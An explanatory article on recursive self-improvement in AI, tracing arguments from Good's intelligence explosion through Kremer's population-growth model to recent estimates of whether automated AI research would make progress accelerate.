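# Self-Amplifying Intelligence and the Pace of Civilizational Change

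## The claim and the four steps it depends on

Self-amplifying intelligence is intelligence that improves its own ability to make further improvements. For artificial intelligence, the idea is that AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build even better ones, until the pace of improvement depends on how fast computers run and no longer on how fast a society can raise, teach and hire people. Some researchers and AI developers also expect science, the economy and eventually institutions to move at the new pace, so that a century of change might fit into a decade.

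The contrast is between biological and computational timescales. A biological timescale is the pace of living processes such as evolution, human generations, education, cell growth and the course of a disease. It takes about thirty years from birth to produce a surgeon, and no hospital can get that particular surgeon sooner by paying more. A computational timescale is the pace at which software can run, copy itself, pass its tests and be retrained. When a phone maker fixes a bug overnight, a hundred million phones can have the fix by the weekend.

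### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000.

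Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because it leaves out a premise about the size and pace of improvements. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, and the next may take longer. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines could keep improving forever but at a slowing pace. Good came close to stating the missing premise when he guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He was assuming large returns on the extra spending, and he offered no evidence for this. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham,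 Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and respond that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the process runs short of some other input.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, added an argument about timescales. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating them in their heads, and that machines running such simulations faster still would gain a comparable lead over humans. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, placed AI at the end of a long history that runs from the first cells to computers. In his account, each stage provides the methods for building the next, and the rate of progress now doubles about every ten years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, replaced Good's certainty with a quantity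 that one could in principle measure, the return on the effort an intelligence puts into becoming more intelligent.

### Tools that help their makers

Nearly every technology helps to make more technology, so loops of some kind are common. A compiler, for example, translates code into instructions a processor can execute. A compiler that makes other programs faster can also be used on itself, and it will then run faster. Using it on itself again brings no further gain, because the faster compiler applies the same optimizations as the slower one. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares this to buying a single bond and spending the interest, which raises the investor's income only once. For income to keep growing, the investor has to keep reinvesting the interest.

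Chip design is a harder case, since engineers do use each generation of chips to design the next. Yudkowsky proposed changing the stock of technology and seeing whether the rate of progress responds. Suppose Intel's engineers had to work on ten-year-old computers, or received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy the designs. He guessed that the next generation of chips, then due after eighteen months, would take nineteen months with the old computers and seventeen with the future ones. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on the old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would string a lot of them together and lose little time. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel, and neither side had figures, but the test is a good one whatever the answer for Intel.

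Then he supposed that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they design. Chips that were six doublings faster would speed up everything they do 64-fold as seen from outside, including the design of the next chip. An AI system that does AI research also runs on computers rather than just using them, so an improvement to the software or hardware improves the researcher along with the tools.

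The loop could be a single program rewriting its own code, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the more likely arrangement, a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automatic tests and data centres. Improvements from one cycle add to the operation's capacity for further improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a usable criterion for this. A system shows "recursive gain" if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources, and if these gains continue along a whole sequence of systems. The compiler does not meet this criterion because its gains do not continue into the second round.

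### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that "recursion" is ambiguous. It can mean growth that accelerates, in which case one has to show that a given loop qualifies. It can also mean a ring of factors, each encouraging the next, but some rings don't produce acceleration, so one has to show that a given ring does.

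Eighteen years later, people use the term "recursive self-improvement" no more consistently. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists three senses. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use it for any feedback in which models' abilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate rises over time. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. But Cunningham (2026) notes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Clark, in a newsletter that same month, described both this "maximalist" version and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies merely compounds.

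Recursive self-improvement began long ago in the loosest sense of the term but has not yet begun in the strictest. The two demanding senses also don't imply each other. AI could take over all of AI research and progress could still slow down, if good ideas became scarce faster than the AI systems improved at research. Progress could also accelerate for years while people still chose the research directions.

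In what follows, recursive self-improvement has the loose sense: AI systems contribute to the making of better AI systems, whether or not humans still take part and whether or not progress speeds up. For the stronger idea Cunningham and colleagues have a separate term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stop growing. The condition about inputs does a lot of work. AI companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people every year, and progress that quickens for that reason is no evidence that AI is amplifying itself. An *intelligence explosion* here means a rapid escalation of AI capabilities that results from AI improving AI. (Cunningham and colleagues reserve that phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a good deal stricter than what most people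 have in mind.)

### Faster, ever faster, infinitely fast

The weakest form of the claim is a constant speed-up. AI research starts to run ten times as fast and stays at that speed, delivering ten years of progress in each calendar year. The effects would still be huge. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power that developers need to reach a given level of AI capability. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that it triples every year for the main phase of training. Fitting ten years of that growth into one year would multiply efficiency by about 59,000. But a constant speed-up needs no loop once it has arrived, because a fixed set of very good AI research tools could provide it.

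A stronger claim is that the speed-up keeps growing, with ten years of progress in the first year, twenty in the second and forty in the third. Kurzweil's forecast has this form, but its speed-up grows much more slowly. He calculated that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. This figure credits each decade with the speed it reaches at its end. Smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000 years, which barely weakens his argument. He also insisted that growth rates remain finite, however steep the curve looks to people living through it. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call growth a "Type I" explosion if its rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date.

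Their "Type II" explosion, also called singular growth, reaches infinity on a particular date. Yudkowsky's example of the engineers shows how a model can produce this. Suppose chip speed doubles after every eighteen months of the engineers' own working time. By the calendar, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, so infinitely many doublings are complete within thirty-six months. Yudkowsky immediately added that known physics rules this out. An infinity in a growth model is best read as the point by which something the model omits, such as a physical limit or a shortage, must have begun to limit growth. David Roodman, whose model of the world economy also goes to infinity, wrote that the real thing "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big".

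The three claims need different evidence. A company that finds its researchers working several times faster than before has evidence for a constant speed-up. To support a growing speed-up, it would have to show that the multiple rises as the models improve and that larger budgets don't contribute to the rise.

### From the laboratory to everything else

All of this concerns progress in AI, and it takes four steps to get from there to a faster civilization. Good could cover the later steps quickly because he defined his machine as better than people at every kind of thinking. The current version of the argument starts with an AI that is good at AI research, which is much easier to build, so the later steps need their own supporting arguments.

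The first step is for AI to do AI research. Some of that work is engineering, such as writing code and training models, and some is deciding which experiments are worth doing and what their results mean. AI does not have to do all of it, but it has to do enough that a better model yields noticeably more research. The work it cannot do stays at human speed and increasingly delays the rest. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might match human researchers at equal cost while slow adoption or regulation keeps humans in the job.

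The gains must then compound. Each new system has to add enough to research output to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examine whether better software alone can keep this going on a constant amount of hardware. If it can, the years it takes to build chip factories and power stations would not prevent very sudden progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

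Third, the gains must carry over into science and production. Narrow capabilities are useful for improving algorithms, while broad ones are useful across the economy. Algorithm research suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check within hours whether a change to the code made training faster. A new crop variety takes a season to test, and a new management structure may never get a clean test. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, narrow capabilities can accelerate without any acceleration in broad capabilities or economic output. This step therefore requires that the skills transfer and that slow physical work not use up the time saved by faster thinking. Anthropic expects the skills to transfer to the rest of science. Charles Jones (2026) stresses the slow parts, which he calls "weak links", and argues that economic growth accelerates only once machines have taken over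 the vast majority of them.

Lastly, institutions must change. Firms have to redesign how they work, governments have to acquire expertise, and courts, schools and regulators have to alter procedures that often exist to slow decisions down. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use, took decades for electricity. Institutions may learn to move faster, perhaps with AI's help. If they don't, change will happen without them, which would also alter the pace of civilization, but hardly in the way enthusiasts describe. Anthropic largely concedes that this step limits the pace, since more intelligence cannot bring forward an election date fixed by a constitution or show what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

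The steps do not form a strict sequence. Richer economies can buy more chips, which strengthens the compounding, so the third step also contributes to the second. Large changes could also come without any compounding. Anthropic expects major changes even if models stopped improving, because so few organisations have integrated them yet.

### Who holds what in 2026

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the chain as a common view among people who work on AI safety: AI does most AI research within a few years, superhuman systems follow soon afterwards, and the world is transformed very soon after that. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both say that the singularity is already here, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks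 of its "foothills". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disputes the first step, citing a study in which AI agents could do the engineering for a research question but could not choose good hypotheses or recognise when to start over. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes the second step and does not expect runaway improvement soon. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, sees the problem in the fourth step, because democracies, economies and legal systems were not built to absorb AI at this rate. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate about AI safety should depend on the second step.

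## How population and ideas sped each other up, and why that slowed

If AI speeds up its own improvement, there will be a precedent in human history. For thousands of years, more people produced more ideas, and better ideas let societies feed more people, who produced still more ideas. World population rose from a few million to several billion, growing faster as it did, until growth slowed in the second half of the twentieth century. Some people expect AI to restart the acceleration by replacing population growth as the source of additional ideas, so it matters how good the evidence for the old loop is and why the loop weakened.

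### Kremer's equation

The loop depends on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. If one farmer eats a loaf, the neighbours can't eat it too, but any number of farmers can copy a better plough. Inventing something takes the same work whether a hundred people use it or a billion. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and everyone can use all of them. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) turns this into a model with two assumptions.

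Malthus argued that when people have more than they need to survive, the population grows until the additional people use up the surplus. Let A be the level of technology and P the population. Because land is fixed, each additional worker adds less output than the last, and total output is A·Pᵅ with α below 1. Income per person is then A·Pᵅ⁻¹. If income always falls back to the same subsistence level, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

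The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast, so the growth rate of technology is gP, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives population a growth rate of gP/(1−α). Writing k for g/(1−α), and multiplying by P to get from the growth rate to the number of people added each year, gives

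dP/dt = kP²

In exponential growth, the right-hand side would be kP and every doubling would take the same time. Here, going from P to 2P takes 1/(2kP) years and going from 2P to 4P takes 1/(4kP) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to 1/(kP) years, at which point the equation gives an infinite population. This is singular growth, as in Yudkowsky's example of the engineers who run on their own chips.

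Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Growth averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and nearly 2% in the 1960s. He found that each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and that the line relating the two passed almost exactly through zero, as the equation requires. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when he gave longer periods more weight. That slope also implies how long each doubling should take:

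| World population | Time implied by Kremer's slope | Actual time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 years | about 112 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 years | about 44 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 years | about 48 years |

The first two rows are impressive for an equation with one constant. The third shows the loop failing, as the world's population reached four billion in about 1974 but took until 2022 to reach eight billion.

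Kremer's second test does not rely on ancient growth rates. When the ice caps melted at the end of the ice age, rising seas cut the Old World off from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Larger regions presumably started with more people, so they should have advanced faster. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas came next with 0.36, and Australia had 0.026. Tasmania had a few thousand people, who lacked the boomerang and had lost the bone tools their ancestors made. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated that the five regions would rank in the same order by technology and land area by chance only once in 120 times.

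Those odds hold only if nothing else favoured the large regions, but Eurasia also had wheat, oxen and horses. The equation also fits the population densities poorly. With k set to match the Old World, it predicts about 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the figure Kremer used. Still, the comparison between regions is decent evidence that a larger population helps technology advance, and it doesn't depend on population estimates for 3000 BC.

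### One curve or a few jumps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. He fitted a sum of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The foraging economy doubled about every 230,000 years, the farming economy every 860 years and the industrial economy every 15 years. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best single curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

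The comparison is biased toward the sum of exponentials, which has eight adjustable numbers, while the single curve has two or three. One of its four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, doesn't match any economy Hanson could easily name and seems to be there to smooth the transition to industry. In a second version, he dropped that term and let the modes blend gradually. This gave industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy was supposed to approach as the transition finished. Hanson also calculated that another jump of the usual size would produce an economy that doubles every week or two. That forecast rests on three earlier jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human foragers.

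Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single curve but used more careful statistics. He let the growth rate of world output vary with output raised to a power B. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows Kremer's equation. With any B above 0, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman also included random shocks, so a plague in one century could delay all later growth. For the years since 10,000 BC he estimated B at 0.55, which makes each doubling take about two thirds as long as the last. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

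Predictions of such dates have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and announced, probably as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

Roodman found that his own curve underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it in recent decades. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his account for general readers, he refitted the curve using only the data before each date and compared the forecast with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulated histories, and since 1990 it has been unusually low relative to them.

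A more basic problem is that most of the population figures are estimates, not measurements. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Kremer and Roodman both rely heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries "little more than guesses". Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off jump explains this at least as well as a smooth acceleration since the invention of farming.

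Kremer argued that random errors would only hide the pattern he found, since an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth after it look too high. Roodman tested the effect of all the early figures being far too high or far too low, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But neither defence covers errors that vary from era to era because the estimators had a particular account of history in mind. Such errors could easily make jumps look like a curve, or the reverse.

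The critics' alternative, a few periods of constant growth, also has problems. One reply to Garfinkel pointed out that it fits badly with the data after 1500, the best available, which show growth speeding up for centuries. In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the real question is whether it is above 0. Roodman also knew of no simple theory that would produce growth in jumps. Even so, he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are over.

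The data show that growth became far faster over ten thousand years, but not whether it did so smoothly. This matters for AI because a smooth curve would suggest a constant mechanism that more minds would strengthen. If growth came in jumps, predicting another would require knowing what caused the earlier ones.

### Fewer children and harder ideas

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to any surplus, but in a more realistic version he let it adjust slowly. When technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person rises, and above a certain income people start having fewer children. So the acceleration eventually raises incomes enough to end itself. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman noted, had halved by 2020. Output kept growing, but the increase went into higher living standards instead of more people.

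Fewer new people matter more if each researcher also discovers less, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found falling research productivity in every industry and product it examined. It measured productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years or so. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), so it halved roughly every ten years. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept adding researchers, which they can't do forever if the population stops growing.

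Some economists think the finding depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling adds 32 million times the original density, so it seems odd to call researchers unproductive because it took more of them. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity in whole economies has always grown by roughly equal steps rather than by a constant percentage, and that the steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion with newer tests. On this view, a falling percentage rate is normal and can be explained without a shortage of ideas. But if research effort rose greatly while the steps stayed the same size, each researcher still contributed less than before.

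Using four decades of data on American firms, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that patents per unit of research spending have risen, while firms' growth has declined once patents are taken into account. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because a company can split one idea into several patents or patent something trivial to block a rival. If the result holds, though, the problem lies somewhere between having an idea and profiting from it. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that large numbers of artificial researchers would remedy a shortage of ideas but might do much less if something else is limiting growth.

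### Replacing births with copies

AI could replace population growth in this loop. Rich societies choose to have fewer children, but factories can make more computers for AI researchers to run on. Output could then buy more researchers again, as surplus grain once did, and the loop would run at the speed of manufacturing and software. In another 1998 paper, which Yudkowsky summarizes, Hanson worked out that if an economy could freely turn computers into skilled workers by running simulations of human brains, world output would end up doubling within months.

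To offset a 6.8% annual decline in research productivity, the chip industry needs about 7% more research labour every year. No human population has grown that fast for long, but a company with enough money can double its stock of computers in a year. If AI systems could do the work of chip researchers, they could offset the decline for quite a while. Making growth accelerate takes more than holding it steady, and the next section works out how much more.

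The comparison with the old loop also assumes that copies of an AI system are as useful as new people. In Kremer's model, each additional person adds an independent chance of a lucky idea, because people live in different places and run into different problems. A million copies of one AI system, trained on the same data, may mostly have the same ideas. Giving them different tasks and information would help, but we can't estimate how much from population history.

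Population growth also added labour. People cleared fields, dug mines and tried out new ploughs, so the labour needed to use ideas grew along with the number of people having them. Copying software adds only thinking. If experiments, building work or customers are scarce, the new loop lacks an input that population growth supplied in the old one.

Finally, the old loop needed no investment plan, because hungry people with more food had more surviving children. But someone has to decide to spend money on AI researchers, and the owners may prefer to spend it on something else. Roodman says his model leaves out this choice between consuming and investing, as well as the limited flow of usable energy. When he added natural resources that economic activity depletes, simulated output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He hoped this was unrealistic, partly because people would react to the shortage,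 but it shows that even when a loop accelerates for a very long time, a model of it may be no guide to how it ends.

### Brains, economies or societies

Population history may be the wrong precedent, and Yudkowsky prefers the evolution of the human brain. His 2013 paper observes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. When people later invented farming, science and computers, they could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in economic history, perhaps with a single system pulling far ahead of everyone else.

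The historian Ian Morris also looks to biology, saying in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that animal brains are the only existing thing we can compare with machine intelligence, however imperfectly. But we can learn little about pace from the comparison, because evolution worked by blind selection on creatures that also had to give birth and find food. The time it took need not match how hard the same step is for an engineer. Yudkowsky calls his own short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

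Hanson takes the growth of the whole economy as his precedent for AI. In Yudkowsky's account of this view, which he notes Hanson had not confirmed, one AI system is a tiny part of a world of billions of people, and its progress depends mostly on tools and discoveries from elsewhere. As AI takes over a growing share of the world's work, growth rises gradually to the new pace. Even so, Hanson expected fast growth, with the economy doubling every month to a year. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the gains stay inside one system or spread through trade and copying as they appear. Economic history supports Hanson on spreading, but, as Yudkowsky objects, all of that evidence comes from workers whose brains nobody could upgrade.

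The sociologist James Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and Agüera y Arcas of Google offer a third precedent. They argue that past leaps in intelligence came more from new ways for many minds to think together, such as language and writing, than from better individual brains. The case of the Tasmanians supports this. They had brains like everyone else's, but there were only a few thousand of them, with no outsiders to learn from, and they lost tools their ancestors had known how to make. Roodman similarly suggests that before language, a better hand axe may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants.

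If the social account is right, a million AI copies working separately would achieve far less than a million that check and reuse each other's results, and the people and companies around them would be part of the same network. This would make it less likely that one machine improves itself in isolation and outpaces everyone else. Progress could still be fast, because software can pass on a discovery in seconds, while people need years of teaching to learn what others already know.

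## When self-improvement compounds and when it fades

Machines could keep designing better machines forever without becoming much better at it than people. Suppose the first machine is 10% better at designing machines than the people who built it, the second is 5% better than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine improves on its predecessor, just as Good assumed, but the gains shrink so fast that no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than people. If every gain were 10%, the tenth machine would be 2.6 times as good as people and the hundredth almost 14,000 times as good.

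Good's argument is consistent with both series, so we can't use it to predict which one will occur. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, from a 2010 paper on the singularity, is that the capacity to design intelligent systems is proportional to intelligence. Whether this rules out the shrinking series depends on what "capacity" means. If it means skill, a machine twice as skilled as its predecessor may still make slower progress if earlier machines have found the easy improvements and the remaining problem is three times as hard. If it means the quality of the systems a designer actually builds, the thesis rules out the shrinking series, but only by assuming that difficulty never outgrows skill. Either way, we still have to find out whether skill or difficulty grows faster.

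### Three kinds of growth

Most models of self-improvement use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is how good the AI is, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how much faster a better AI improves. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. That percentage rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Kremer's equation for population is the case where r is 2.

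Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives these results:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | What happens later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | A is infinite after 3.4 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | A is infinite after about 15 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | growth stays exponential |
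| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | every doubling is slower |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand, so A can become very large even when growth fades. With r at 0.8, those doublings take twenty years instead of ten, and the next thousandfold gain takes far longer.

The cases look much alike at first. An eightfold improvement takes 2.8 years if r is 1.1 and 3.5 years if r is 0.8. Because these times differ by only eight months, observers would have to measure A very precisely to know by then whether they were in an explosion or a slowdown.

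A also has no obvious scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the usual measure researchers use to compare them, have risen roughly linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially, so r is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the strength scale. Economists mostly avoid this problem by letting A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which has natural units because everyone can agree on what it means to need half as much computing power.

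The equation dA/dt = kA^r also makes fast growth look more explosive than it has to be, because any r above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this comes from using a power of A. If dA/dt is A·log(A) instead, the growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. For example, an AI that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after would be growing super-exponentially, and could continue that pattern forever without reaching infinity.

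Whether growth is singular depends on the total time that further gains will take through all higher levels of A, which nobody has observed. A few years of measurements with r above 1 would therefore be evidence for an explosion but not proof, and a few years with r below 1 wouldn't rule one out.

### AI researchers that multiply themselves

The exponent r combines the skill of the researchers with the difficulty of their problem. A model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995 separates them:

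dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ measures how well research scales with the number of people working at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, the percentage growth that the same researchers can produce falls by 16% every time A doubles.

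With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth fade. This is the situation Bloom and colleagues found in industry after industry, where companies kept up the pace only by hiring. AI changes it because better software produces more researchers. If C is the computing power available for research, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, since doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

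dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When computing power is constant, this again has the form dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the research workforce's output by 2^λ and the difficulty of the next percentage gain by 2^β, so growth speeds up if output rises by more than difficulty.

The ratio λ/β is also the return to research, the percentage gain in efficiency that a 1% increase in research effort yields in the long run. We can therefore estimate the ratio without knowing λ or β. If research effort and efficiency have both doubled every year for a long time, the return is 1.

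Many authors also call this ratio r. The exponent and the ratio are always on the same side of 1, but they can differ considerably. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, the return to research is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05. If the first doubling takes a year, an exponent of 1.05 leads to infinity after about 29 years. Someone who mistook the 1.2 for the exponent would expect it in less than eight years. From here on, r means only the exponent.

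Because A stands for efficiency, the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as roughly a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence whenever that brought larger gains. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure whether leaving out intelligence makes the estimate too low or too high. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little, so numbers alone may not help much. Greater intelligence might help research far more than greater numbers, but it may also have grown more slowly than efficiency, and there is little data on either question.

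Ho and Whitfill also think people are stretching Jones's equation well beyond the conditions it was meant for. Jones was describing whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. AI labour could grow by factors of ten within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

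### Is the return to research above 1?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the return to research for image-recognition software at about 1.4, meaning that each time the number of researchers doubled, the software's efficiency doubled 1.4 times. In a 2025 report that drew heavily on Epoch's estimates, Eth and Davidson argued that if AI took over AI research, better software alone could plausibly keep progress accelerating. With a constant number of human researchers, progress would still fade, and it would take AI labour to keep it accelerating.

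Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the same 1.4 and adjusted it for the differences between image recognition in the past and automated AI research in the future:

| Reason for the adjustment | Return to research |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
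| Work after the main training phase adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Developers use up many of the easier improvements before 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. About 60% of that range is above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use, which matches their 60% chance that progress accelerates once AI does all the research. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but the 60% depends on a few judgement calls. Without the adjustment for work after the main training phase, for example, the median would have been about 0.8.

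Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1, but the ranges were wide enough to include values below 1. Papers are also a poor measure of effort, because ideas move between fields. Modern language models rely on "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to work on image recognition, and a count of language papers leaves that work out.

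They then tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power since late 2022. Efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 0.96. But this measure leaves out research done elsewhere, which OpenAI also benefits from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

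These returns assume that computing power for experiments grows along with the amount of labour. If only labour grows, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the return is a third as large, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced theirs by only a quarter for the same reason, from 4 to 3. If they had reduced it by two thirds, their median would have been about 0.5. The most important disagreement between the two pairs is probably over how well researchers can make do with fewer experiments.

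### How big an explosion?

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after AI took over the research. Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Progress speeds up by much less, because some work overlaps and the company has no more computers than before. In one of the paper's calculations, software progress speeds up 15-fold. The simulation uses speed-ups of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

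It also includes a ceiling on software improvement, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which they estimate performs about 10^24 basic operations in thirty years of learning. Training an AI that could automate AI research might take 10^28, so matching human learning would be a 10,000-fold improvement. They add gains that evolution couldn't make, such as learning from thousands of years of material and sharing knowledge directly between copies. In total, they allow for an improvement of between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. As software approaches the ceiling, the return to research falls towards zero.

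They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the progress that came from more computing power. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new kind of AI.

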